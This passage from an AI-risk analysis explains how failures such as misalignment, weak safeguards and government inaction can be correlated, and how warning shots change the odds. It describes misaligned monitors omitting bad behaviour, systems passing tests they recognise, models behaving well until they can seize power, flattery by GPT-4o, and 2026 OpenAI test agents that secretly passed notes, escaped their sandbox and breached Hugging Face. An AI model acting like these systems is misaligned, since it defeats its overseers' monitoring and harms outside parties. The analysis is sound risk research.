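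Dung and Mai concluded that researchers should often favour a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest, even over a somewhat more reliable one that fails in the same conditions.

### When one AI system checks another

The same concern applies when developers use one language model to check another's work. Two models that learned from similar data, or began as copies of the same model, may make the same mistakes. Suppose each is wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases, and the checker misses 10% of the first model's mistakes. If both are wrong in 6% of cases, the checker misses 60% of them. Each model's accuracy is 90% either way, so to tell these situations apart, a developer has to run both models on the same cases and count how often they are wrong together.

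Dung and Mai note that AI feedback has worked even when the model giving it and the model receiving it started from the same point. This shows that a closely related checker can improve average behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that such a checker can reduce rare, serious mistakes, because training can improve the average without correcting the errors that neither model recognises.

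## When failure at one step weakens the next safeguard

Two AI models can miss the same mistakes because they learned from similar data. A misaligned system could also damage the safeguards around it, which would directly link failure at one step to failure at the next. This is most likely where developers rely on their advanced AI systems to keep other AI systems safe. A misaligned system that monitors others might leave bad behaviour out of its reports, and one that does safety research might design tests that look thorough but catch little. A power-seeking system might also take the less technical routes Carlsmith listed, such as lobbying against monitoring and enforcement or spreading mistrust within the institutions that would have to respond.

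### The running example without a shared cause

Suppose no outside factor affects both steps, and the safeguards would be too weak in 32% of cases if the AI systems left them alone. Then the safeguards are too weak from the start in 16 of the 50 invented cases with misaligned systems. They would have been strong enough in the other 34, but the misaligned systems disable or corrupt them in 18 of those.

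| | Too weak from the start | Weakened by the systems | Strong enough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems misaligned | 16 | 18 | 16 | 50 |
| Systems not misaligned | 16 | 0 | 34 | 50 |
| All cases | 32 | 18 | 50 | 100 |

The safeguards are too weak in 34 of the 50 cases with misaligned systems, so P(B|A) is 0.68. They are too weak in 16 of the other 50, so P(B|not A) is 0.32. The chain rule gives 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34. The difficulty of alignment produced the same totals earlier, but misalignment caused none of the weak safeguards there, whereas here it causes them in 18 of the 34 joint failures.

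If an analyst overlooks the link, the size of the error depends on how they estimate the chance that safeguards are too weak. An analyst who uses the rate across all 100 cases, 0.5, would get 0.25. An analyst who judges the safeguards by their design, without considering what a misaligned system might do to them, would use 0.32 and get 0.16, less than half the true figure.

To adjust for the link, the analyst replaces that one number with 0.68. P(A) stays at 0.5, because in this example the state of the safeguards doesn't affect whether the systems are misaligned. Later steps also keep their probabilities unless they have links of their own. Suppose the third step is that governments fail to intervene, with a 50% chance whatever happens at the first two. The chance of all three is then 17%, compared with 26% if all three shared one cause.

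In each row of the next table, every step has an unconditional probability of 50%.

| Source of the dependence | Two steps | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| A direct link between the first two steps only | 34% | 17% | 2.1% |
| A direct link from each step to the next | 34% | 23.1% | 7.3% |
| One shared cause behind every step | 34% | 26% | 13.1% |

When each step affects only the next one, the chance of every later step stays at 68%, because once we know that the previous step held, knowing about the steps before it doesn't change the estimate. With a shared cause, the chance of each later step keeps rising towards 80%. An analyst who finds a correlation between the first two steps should therefore raise the probabilities of later steps only if they have reason to think those steps are also linked, or that the same cause affects them.

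Analysts can estimate P(B|A) by assuming that the system is misaligned and then judging the safeguards. Some researchers do this in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) cites Balesni and colleagues (2024), who make this conservative assumption and explicitly decline to argue that the system is aligned. If the safeguards include an AI monitor, the analyst should also ask whether the monitor would still do its job under the same assumption.

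### Pressure on other developers to deploy

People's decisions can also create a direct link between steps. Carlsmith expected the less responsible developers to start using advanced systems despite the risk of misalignment, and others to feel pressure to do the same or get left behind. In a bad version of this race, each developer's risk-taking pushes its rivals to take more risk or drop out, which then pushes the first developer to take even more risk.

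Suppose one developer has a 30% chance of deploying a system without adequate testing. A second developer also has a 30% chance if the first holds back, but a 60% chance if it doesn't. The chance that both do so is 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%, twice the 9% if neither influenced the other. But the chance that at least one does so is 51% either way, because the second developer's risk rises only if the first has already deployed without adequate testing. So this link matters most when harm builds up across many systems, a possibility Carlsmith took seriously, and less if a single bad deployment is enough for catastrophe.

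Carlsmith didn't treat a race to the bottom on safety as inevitable. He noted that drug companies also gain from being first to market but haven't fallen into such a race, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces have set a high enough minimum standard. Cautious AI developers might also refuse to cut back on safety, but he worried that the most powerful systems could then end up with the least cautious developers.

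Several developers may also deploy incautiously for the same reason, such as a widespread belief that alignment is easy. Their decisions would then have a shared cause, and one developer's decision to wait would do little to change what the others did.

### Four layers of protection

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), estimated the risk from AI by asking how humanity might survive it. They described four possible layers of protection:

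1. **Technical plateau**: the science proves too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI.
2. **Cultural plateau**: humanity bans the research that would lead to it, perhaps after an accident.
3. **Alignment**: people build extremely powerful AI, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
4. **Oversight**: some of these systems do have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

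In the "Swiss cheese" model, each layer of protection is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens only if something passes through a hole in every slice. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests using several independent and overlapping layers for the same reason, and compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective alone.

Cappelen and colleagues multiplied the chance that the technical plateau fails, the chance that a ban fails if there is no technical plateau, the chance that alignment fails if both plateaus have failed, and the chance that oversight fails if the other three have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of success at the point where humanity needs it, the risk of destruction is

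0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%.

They compared this to tossing four coins, where humanity tosses the next coin only if the previous one lands tails. "Destruction" here means extinction, near-extinction or loss of human autonomy over a period of a few thousand years. The 50% figures are those of an imagined "moderate optimist". The risk is about 66% if each layer has a 10% chance of success, and 1 in 10,000 if each has a 90% chance.

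The paper first describes the challenges facing each layer as structurally independent of those facing the others, but later acknowledges some overlap between alignment and oversight. If AI systems and humans are competing for resources and control, the systems will be harder both to align and to oversee. This competition is a shared cause, and anyone estimating the fourth number should allow for it.

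### Grossi's objection

Marco Grossi's commentary *What are the odds?* (2025) describes a direct link between the same two layers, alignment and oversight. Grossi argues that people will probably need AI to oversee extremely powerful AI, and that this oversight works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. A failure of alignment would therefore also cause part of oversight to fail.

He split oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that don't, and treated the two as equally likely. If alignment has failed, the first kind is unavailable, so he halved the chance that oversight succeeds from 50% to 25%. The chance that it fails rises to 75%, and the total becomes

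0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%.

Grossi called this roughly a 33% increase, but the rise from 6.25 to 9.375 is 50%. The difference is a third of the new figure, which may explain the error.

Whether the adjustment is needed depends on what the original 50% meant. Cappelen and colleagues asked for the chance that oversight succeeds given that alignment has failed. Someone who answers that question with 50% should already have excluded any method that needs aligned AI, so halving the number again would count the same link twice. Grossi quotes their explanation and accepts their formula. He is criticizing someone who knows nothing about the layers and assigns 50% to each by default. He is right that this person should reconsider after noticing that much of oversight may depend on alignment. But his objection concerns how to choose the fourth number, and the model accepts any value for it.

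Grossi's assumptions also aren't quite consistent. He supposes that aligned AI always provides working oversight. If alignment has a 50% chance of success, then aligned AI provides working oversight 50% of the time. But he also supposes that oversight by aligned AI makes up exactly half of all successful oversight, so oversight would have to succeed 100% of the time. It couldn't then fail in 75% of the cases where alignment fails.

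A slightly different assumption does give his result. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people end up with oversight that relies on aligned AI, and a 50% chance that they end up with oversight that doesn't. Each kind works half the time if nothing it relies on has failed. Once alignment has failed, only the second kind can work, so the chance that oversight succeeds is half of 50%, or 25%. The original 50% was therefore the chance that oversight works when alignment has succeeded, but the calculation requires the chance that it works when alignment has failed.

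| Chance that oversight relies on an earlier layer | Chance that oversight fails once the earlier layers have failed | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6.25% |
| One half | 75% | 9.4% |
| Two thirds | 83.3% | 10.4% |
| Certain | 100% | 12.5% |

In the last row, oversight adds no protection, so humanity has three layers instead of four. Grossi expected the dependence on aligned AI to grow if AI becomes pervasive, which would move the estimate towards that row. With these numbers, the link can at most double the risk.

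### When one step partly contains another

Grossi reached the 10.4% in the third row by also counting bans on powerful AI as a crude kind of oversight. Oversight could then rely on alignment, on a ban, or on neither, and he gave each possibility a one-third chance. The fourth layer is needed only after alignment and the ban have both failed, which leaves a one-third chance that oversight relies on neither and a one-sixth chance that it works.

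This second rise is much less convincing. Cappelen and colleagues defined oversight as a way of dealing with extremely powerful systems that already exist, and listed a ban as a separate layer. Anyone using the word in their sense would have left bans out of the original 50%, so there is nothing to subtract. If Grossi had found a fourth kind of oversight that the earlier failures also ruled out, the same method would have raised the risk to 10.9%, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI. He acknowledges that his argument rests on the principle of indifference, the controversial rule that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. Under this rule, the answer depends on how many possibilities the analyst lists.

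The first rise could also come partly from definitions. If an analyst counts aligned AI "overseeing itself" as oversight, some oversight disappears by definition when alignment fails, even if no system damages it. The analyst can avoid this by defining the fourth step more narrowly, as oversight of systems that are not aligned.

Suppose instead that a company uses one AI system to monitor another, and the misaligned system persuades the monitor to stay silent. The alignment failure then causes the oversight failure, which is a separate event. If the same faulty training has made both systems misaligned, the two failures share a cause. All three situations can give the same chance that oversight fails once alignment has failed, and the model uses only that chance. But cutting off contact between the two systems would help only the company whose monitor can be persuaded.

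Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied to four published commentaries in December 2025. Grossi's was not among them, and they did not discuss his calculation, but their reply to Leonard Dung bears on it. Dung had described a future with many superhuman AI systems, where aligned ones hold back misaligned ones. Cappelen and his coauthors were willing to count this as a fifth way to survive, or to widen "oversight" to include it. They connected it to research on scalable oversight, where developers use AI they already trust to test the safety of more capable AI.

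Some systems may be misaligned while the ones checking them are not, which weakens Grossi's assumption that AI-based oversight is useless once alignment has failed. Suppose that after alignment has failed elsewhere, oversight that relies on aligned AI still works 25% of the time, and oversight that doesn't works 50% of the time. If each kind is equally likely, oversight fails 62.5% of the time and the total risk is 7.8%. This is still above 6.25%, but the rise is half as large as Grossi's.

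It is uncertain how much the trusted systems would help. In their original paper, Cappelen and colleagues doubted that AI-assisted safety would reliably keep pace with AI capabilities. They expected periods when new abilities outran the methods for controlling them, and thought the risk from these periods could add up to a high total over thousands of years.

### Cascading failures in safety engineering

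Safety engineers have separate names for failures that spread and failures that share an origin. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), which gives the vocabulary for car electronics in the ISO 26262 standard, classes both as dependent failures. In a cascading failure, one element fails and causes another to fail. In a common cause failure, two or more elements fail as a direct result of the same event or root cause.

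*The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) gives an aircraft example of a common cause, in which debris from a burst engine disables several components at once. *Investigating SCADA Failures in Interdependent Critical Infrastructure Systems* (2014) gives an example of cascading failure, a software bug in the alarm system of a power company's control room in Ohio. Operators who don't know that their alarms have stopped may let a small fault spread. The same paper describes a third type, escalating failure, in which one disruption worsens another that began independently. Misaligned systems that exploit safeguards already too weak to stop them would fit this description and would increase the damage without changing P(B|A).

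According to ISO, one kind of dependent failure, a cascading failure, can be the root cause of the other, a common cause failure. For example, a misaligned system might corrupt a log of its own actions that an automatic monitor, a human reviewer and an outside auditor all rely on. Misalignment damages the log directly, and the three checks then fail together because they share it. An analyst who linked misalignment directly to each check, but otherwise treated the checks as independent, would underestimate the chance that all three fail.

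*Independence and Non-interference* (2009), a paper on car electronics, says independence is especially necessary between a function and the safety mechanism that protects against its failure. It also distinguishes independence from absence of interference. As the consultancy exida explains in *iso 26262 independence and related terms*, "freedom from interference" in ISO 26262 means that no cascading failure between elements violates a safety goal. The term doesn't take common causes into account. A developer could therefore prevent an AI system from affecting its monitor, but the two could still make the same mistakes if they began as copies of one model.

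## How visible misalignment could prompt caution and make later steps less likely

A misaligned system may damage its safeguards, but it may also give people a reason to strengthen them. Suppose an AI system tries to copy itself out of a test environment and its developer detects the attempt. The developer might delay the launch or add more monitoring, and rival developers might check their own systems for the same fault. This is still a direct link from misalignment to the safeguards, but it makes weak safeguards less likely.

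Carlsmith compared AI with aviation to argue that visible misalignment could prompt caution. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay in the air, we wouldn't expect constant crashes, because people would stop flying. Companies also have a financial reason to avoid accidents. He cited an estimate that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX led to about $20 billion in direct costs, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

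If alignment is a problem, he expected the problem to appear first in fairly weak systems, which are easier to stop and worse at predicting when people will catch them. A warning shot is misbehaviour that people notice and contain, and that reveals a wider problem. Serious incidents of this kind could set off what he called corrective feedback loops, in which companies recall products and governments pass laws or sign agreements. A frightening enough failure might even bring global bans that would otherwise be out of the question. One precedent he gave is that countries such as the US reduced their use of nuclear power after well-publicised accidents, though he thought this plausibly did more harm than good.

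### From misbehaviour to an effective response

Misalignment leads to stronger safeguards only if the system misbehaves while people can still contain it, and someone notices the behaviour and attributes it to misalignment. Decision-makers must then change their beliefs and act, and their action must work.

A capable system may give no warning, because if it can predict which attempts at gaining power would get it caught, it can wait. Carlsmith therefore expected warning shots to become rarer as systems improve, whether or not alignment techniques improve too. People might then wrongly conclude that developers had fixed the earlier problems, or that those problems came from a lack of intelligence. In a footnote he added that the period of open misbehaviour could be very short, or never happen, because a system may need much the same understanding to see the benefits of power as to see the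 consequences of getting caught.

When a system misbehaves, the evidence may sit unread in a log or never leave the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers report any concerning autonomous behaviour they see when using their own models, such as attempts at unauthorised actions. It sets a deliberately low threshold so that developers disclose possible warning signs before anyone has confirmed misalignment. This will probably also produce more false alarms, which could make readers take the reports less seriously.

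Contained incidents are difficult to attribute because they have, by definition, done limited harm, and people can easily call them bugs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an early version of a leading chatbot that, according to one user, threatened to blackmail and hack them. The report calls the chatbot misaligned because nobody intended such outputs, but considers it unclear whether such incidents foreshadow behaviour that could contribute to a loss of control.

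People may also accept that one company's system was misaligned but blame only that company's methods. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* argues instead that egregious misalignment in any leading model is evidence that alignment is hard in general (the shared cause in the earlier example), so other developers should explain why they don't expect similar misalignment in their own models.

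Decision-makers need time to absorb evidence of misalignment. If capabilities grow quickly, the first serious warning shot may come only shortly before systems that are much harder to control. Some responses, such as recalling a product, are quick, but research and international agreements take longer.

Even people who believe the warning may not act on it. Carlsmith thought it plausible that nearly all reasonably cautious developers and governments would know that certain systems tended to seek power, and that others would use them anyway. Some of these users would think the risk smaller, and others would accept it for profit or a competitive advantage. He compared this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, senior politicians began paying attention in the late 1960s, and scientists began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem was still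 growing when he wrote in 2021. He acknowledged that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to attribute, which would make a response more likely.

An incident can also increase the demand for AI. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* notes that a backlash may weaken if the event seems to justify more investment in AI or wider use of it. For example, a cyberattack by a misaligned system might persuade governments to buy AI defences. Their response may also depend on which proposals are ready, since governments in a crisis often adopt policies that are already written and look easy to carry out.

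Finally, the action may fail. Recognising a problem doesn't solve it, as Carlsmith pointed out, and a developer may correct the behaviour it saw while leaving the system's aims unchanged. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book, goes further. It suggests that even a large and fairly unambiguous warning might get a minimal response, or one that backfires disastrously, and compares this to the COVID pandemic. The pandemic is better evidence of clumsy action than of inaction, since many governments took drastic measures within weeks.

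### How visibility changes the probability

Let V be "the misalignment is visible", meaning that the system misbehaves, somebody notices, and they recognise misalignment as the cause. Averaging over the visible and hidden cases gives

P(B|A) = P(V|A) × P(B|A,V) + P(not V|A) × P(B|A,not V).

Suppose the safeguards are too weak 20% of the time if the misalignment is visible, because people usually respond, and 80% of the time if it is hidden. If 60% of misaligned systems are visibly misaligned,

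P(B|A) = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44.

With P(A) at 0.5, the joint probability is 0.22. If only 20% are visibly misaligned, P(B|A) rises to 0.68 and the joint probability to 0.34, as in the earlier versions of the running example.

The two steps are positively correlated if P(B|A) is higher than P(B|not A), the chance that safeguards are too weak when the systems are not misaligned, and negatively correlated if P(B|A) is lower. The next table uses an assumed value of 0.5 for P(B|not A).

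| Share of misaligned systems that are visibly misaligned | P(B\|A) | Joint probability | Effect of A on the chance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.40 | raises it |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.34 | raises it |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | none |
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.22 | lowers it |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.10 | lowers it |

Treating the steps as independent would give 0.25 in every row, which is too high if most of the misalignment is visible and too low if most of it is hidden. The point at which the error changes direction depends on how often safeguards are too weak around systems that are not misaligned. If that were just 32% of the time, as in the earlier tables, misalignment would make weak safeguards less likely only if it was visible in more than 80% of cases.

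The 20% figure also assumes a good response. Suppose the safeguards would be too weak 80% of the time if nobody responded to visible misalignment, and that an effective response always fixes them. The figure then falls to 20% only if decision-makers respond effectively in three-quarters of the visible cases. They would have to change their minds, act, and choose something that works, with about a 91% chance of success at each stage. At 70% each, they would respond effectively only about a third of the time. With 60% visibility, P(B|A) would then be about 0.64 instead of 0.44, and misalignment would make weak safeguards more likely even though people usually saw the misalignment.

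People's responses may explain only part of the gap between 20% and 80%. Careful developers are more likely both to catch misalignment and to have strong safeguards already, so carefulness is a shared cause. Making misalignment easier to see in a careless developer's system might therefore help less than the formula implies.

If Carlsmith is right that more capable systems show fewer warning signs, the correlation could change sign over time. Early systems might misbehave clumsily and prompt caution, while later ones might hide their aims and face weaker safeguards. Success in responding to the early incidents would then be weak evidence that the later cases will be handled well.

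### Garfinkel's more hopeful view

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thinks people are fairly likely to see serious misalignment coming. Carlsmith quotes him as saying in 2020 that, if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic. They would presumably stop building systems that kept failing in the same frightening way, and would have time to look for solutions.

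Garfinkel developed the idea while reviewing Carlsmith's report, in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. He argued that there is a very large gap between a harmless personal assistant and a system that can conquer the world. A system that crossed this gap gradually, through human feedback, would along the way show behaviour such as incompetent attempts at conquest or minor acts of violence and manipulation. Training would keep pushing the system in that direction only if the people giving feedback misjudged this behaviour badly and consistently over a long period.

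He was less confident about systems that plan. A system that tests ideas in internal simulations people can't read might develop dangerous strategies without showing any of the intermediate behaviour. This would be especially likely if its developers didn't realise it was planning.

Carlsmith replied that he was much less worried about people rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about them rewarding good behaviour that came from bad motives. For example, a system trained to do science might come to want knowledge regardless of the consequences, and work out that it should behave well until nobody could stop it. He conceded that this is a fairly specific story and that he would feel much better if he knew it would never happen. Their disagreement is partly about P(V|A), and gradual progress alone doesn't settle it, because a system that improves gradually could still learn to hide its aims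 before it did anything alarming.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 15% |
| 4. Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 30% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% |
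| Whole argument, including steps 1 and 2 | 5% | 0.4% |

Garfinkel identified step 3 as the most important point of disagreement. If developers notice bad behaviour during training and train it away, the system they deploy may not be misaligned. In the running example, this lowers P(A) without changing P(B|A). His low figure for step 3 reflects both his confidence in warnings and his doubts about whether most goals would lead a system to seek power.

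Reviewing Carlsmith's report moved Garfinkel towards Carlsmith's view of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned. He wrote that the report's discussion of this changed his views more than any other part. He could therefore expect people to notice misalignment and still doubt that they would all act on it.

### Counting the response only once

The 65% Carlsmith gave to step 4 already allows for warning shots. The first reason he listed for the other 35% was that he expected a good number of them before any failure on that scale, so the step can hold only if people have not responded to them adequately. He also thought that the systems' capabilities and planning horizons might be limited, and that the people involved would have strong incentives to avoid such expensive mistakes. Taking another 30% off his total estimate because of warning shots, which would reduce it from 5.1%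 to 3.6%, would count people's response to them twice.

An analyst who disagrees with Carlsmith about warning shots should change his 65% for step 4 itself. Carlsmith didn't say how much each of his reasons contributed to the other 35%, but suppose he expected misalignment to be visible in 70% of cases, and gave step 4 a 56% chance if it is visible and 86% if it is hidden. The weighted average is 65%. Someone who accepted the 56% and 86% but expected visible misalignment in only 30% of cases would get 77% for step 4, and the total would rise to 6.1%.

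Step 5 needs similar care. By that step, any earlier warnings have failed to prevent the $1 trillion of damage, but an analyst can still account for the response to the damage itself, which might be much stronger than the response to a contained incident.

Garfinkel found steps 4 and 5 hard to judge separately. Damage of $1 trillion could mean a financial crash, a pandemic caused by a laboratory leak, or a policy that slows economic growth, and some of these would be much more frightening than others to someone worried about losing control. He would have preferred to skip step 4 and estimate permanent disempowerment directly. His figures for the two steps multiply to 15%, compared with 26% for Carlsmith's. A single estimate would avoid the need to assign each response to a step, but it would also make it harder to see how much the estimate relies on people responding.

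### When an accident leads to a ban

The strongest response would be to stop developing more powerful AI, which Cappelen and colleagues treat as one of humanity's four layers of protection. A ban would require decision-makers to believe that AI is extremely dangerous and that its risks outweigh its benefits, and to coordinate with each other. The paper quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in 2024 that there was no emergency yet, only a line on a graph. An accident could create such an emergency and make a ban more likely.

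An accident might also help parties coordinate by creating a Schelling point, an option so obvious that they can settle on it with little negotiation. For example, if a particular capability caused the accident, governments might agree to ban that capability.

Cappelen and colleagues name several features that would make an accident more likely to lead to a ban. One is size, because larger accidents are more persuasive, but they are also less likely to happen.

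| Size of accident | Chance that it happens | Chance of a ban if it happens | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Large | 30% | 20% | 6.0% |
| Enormous | 3% | 70% | 2.1% |

With these numbers, a ban is most likely to result from a large accident, although an enormous one would be far more persuasive. With other numbers, a ban could be most likely to result from a small accident, if small accidents were common enough. An accident can also be so destructive that a ban afterwards would protect very little.

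Another condition is that an AI system clearly caused the accident. People will be tempted to blame human error, particularly if someone approved the system's actions or ignored an alarm. It must also be hard to prevent similar accidents with a small change to the system. If the developer offers a plausible fix, governments will probably accept it and let development continue. A fix that only appears to work could therefore be worse than none, because it would remove the pressure for a ban without making the next system safer.

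A near miss could prompt caution without an accident if it convinced people that they had narrowly avoided a disaster. Supporters of a ban might even fake a near miss, but if anyone exposed the fake, later warnings could be harder to believe.

Harm from a technology has only sometimes led people to hold it back. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island greatly affected nuclear reactor construction in the US, although it injured nobody. But Cappelen and colleagues note that car crashes kill over a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, and people have not banned cars or most polluting devices. Those deaths are spread out and familiar, while the benefits of cars are obvious to their users. An AI accident might resemble either kind of case, depending on how much people already relied on the system that caused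 it. None of the accidents that prompted caution has held back a technology for a thousand years, the kind of period the paper's estimate covers.

Accidents also create a dependence between two of the layers in the four-layer model. Suppose that the chance of a ban is 60% if alignment would otherwise fail, because misaligned systems cause more accidents, and 40% if it would succeed. If either is equally likely at the start, the overall chance of a ban is still 50%. But the absence of a ban is now some evidence that there were few alarming accidents, which lowers the chance that alignment fails from 50% to 40%. With the other layers at 50%, the risk of destruction is

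0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 5%,

compared with 6.25% before. Someone whose 50% for alignment already assumed that there had been no ban shouldn't make this change. It would also be wrong if misaligned systems mostly hid their aims, since they would then cause few accidents and the absence of a ban would say little about alignment.

### When apparently good behaviour earns wider deployment

A misaligned system that behaves well can make people less cautious. Carlsmith didn't expect anyone to deploy an obviously useless or disobedient system. He was more worried about systems that perform very well in testing, because people will find them hard to resist deploying.

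He illustrated this with an imaginary species of chimpanzee, engineered to be much more intelligent than humans. Scientists keep the chimps in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimps don't care about helping people, but with the right rewards they can design vaccines and plan election campaigns. When a pandemic begins, there is strong pressure to use them. People who refuse lose elections or fall behind business rivals, so the chimps gain influence in more and more places, until some of them have a good opportunity to take power. Garfinkel said this analogy had moved him a little.

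Testing provides less reassurance when the system understands the tests. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and aligned systems always pass. If a misaligned system passes only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to 17%. If a misaligned system can recognise the tests and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to 47%. A developer who expands deployment equally in both cases ignores how much weaker the evidence is in the second.

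A misaligned system with long-term aims could keep cooperating long after deployment, until the risk of getting caught was worth taking, for instance because other misaligned systems had already caused widespread disruption. In the meantime, its good record might persuade people to reduce monitoring. Suppose that, when misalignment is hidden, this raises the chance that safeguards are too weak from 80% to 90%. If misalignment has a 20% chance of being visible, P(B|A) then rises from 0.68 to 0.76, and the joint probability from 0.34 to 0.38.

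People would trust aligned systems just as much, so the safeguards on those systems would probably weaken too. The correlation between misalignment and weak safeguards might therefore stay the same or even shrink while the probability of having both rises. An analyst who looked only for a stronger correlation could miss the added risk.

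## What developers and governments have done when AI misbehaviour became visible

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and published an account of it with dates, so we can see fairly precisely which steps between the misbehaviour and an effective response worked and which failed.

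### From the first signs to a response

The problems began in May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), while the company was training research models it didn't intend to release. Agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave notes for each other in a shared software service, and then to reach the internet through it. An internal team saw some of this in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the agents' notes. The staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

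On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The security team closed the routes it knew about and rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed. The rebuild happened to erase the notes, which the leaders in charge of the repair didn't know about. By 8 July the agents had found a new way to exchange notes and were back on the internet, looking for answers to a very difficult cybersecurity test. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. OpenAI found out only after an alert on 19 July led to a wider investigation. It disclosed its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

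OpenAI's staff had three chances to act before the break-in, spread over about six weeks. Each time, someone noticed something, but nobody with the authority to stop the runs recognised a wider misalignment problem. The July fix repaired the damage but did not change the agents' behaviour. The agents had concealed little and often stated bluntly in their written reasoning what they were doing. OpenAI later found that its current system for monitoring such reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company already used such monitors elsewhere but did not run them on these evaluations.

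Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it immediately halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When staff receive the most serious kind of alert, they must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The 27 June alert was genuine, so this rule would have stopped the evaluation if OpenAI had ranked the alert in the most serious category.

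OpenAI kept its customer products and smaller training runs going during the pause, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, more than five weeks after the alert that exposed the attack. By 23 October, OpenAI was writing in *Securing our frontier model training environment* about resuming frontier training, so the hold probably ended within about three months.

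### Misalignment or dangerous capability

Another reason for the slowdown was an upcoming OpenAI model called Astra, which had no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra and that it was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company's safety policy had committed it to pausing development at that threshold.

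A developer might hold back a perfectly obedient system because criminals could misuse it. Such caution is evidence about how companies treat dangerous capability, but it doesn't help estimate how misalignment affects the safeguards.

The order of events partly separates the two causes. OpenAI halted the riskiest research runs immediately after the July incident, more than two weeks before its announcement about Astra, so Astra's abilities are unlikely to explain that halt. It is harder to tell what caused the longer slowdown. OpenAI named both causes in its statement of 18 August, but told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release had been delayed by some weeks because "everything was paused after Hugging Face".

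Political pressure may have played a part too. TechSpot noted that OpenAI announced the slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down. That might explain why the announcement came in mid-August, but the first halt came weeks earlier. Several senior safety staff had also left the company. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If he is right, visible misalignment can make a company more cautious by leading employees to threaten to leave.

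Some other well-known restrictions were mainly about capability. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was very good at hacking. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. The stated reason was security. Two weeks before that report, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Export controls govern who can obtain a technology, so they are much better suited to preventing misuse than misalignment. Both government actions came before OpenAI detected the July attack, so neither can have been a response to it.

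Lists of AI incidents often mix cases of actual misbehaviour with cases of concern about what a model might be able to do. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, with summaries that AI writes from press coverage. Its entry *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026) concerns what Astra might be able to do. An analyst who counted it as a pause that followed visible misalignment would overstate how often visible misalignment leads to a pause.

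### Models that OpenAI withdrew or held back

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so heavily that it praised plainly bad ideas. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It admitted that some of its expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but said it had released the update anyway because its other tests looked good. It promised to treat such problems as a reason to block a launch.

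OpenAI responded quickly to behaviour that it hadn't intended and that millions of people could see. Responding was also very easy, since OpenAI had the earlier version ready and lost little by going back to it. Flattery is also very different from seeking power, so the case is weak evidence of how developers would treat a more dangerous fault in a more profitable system.

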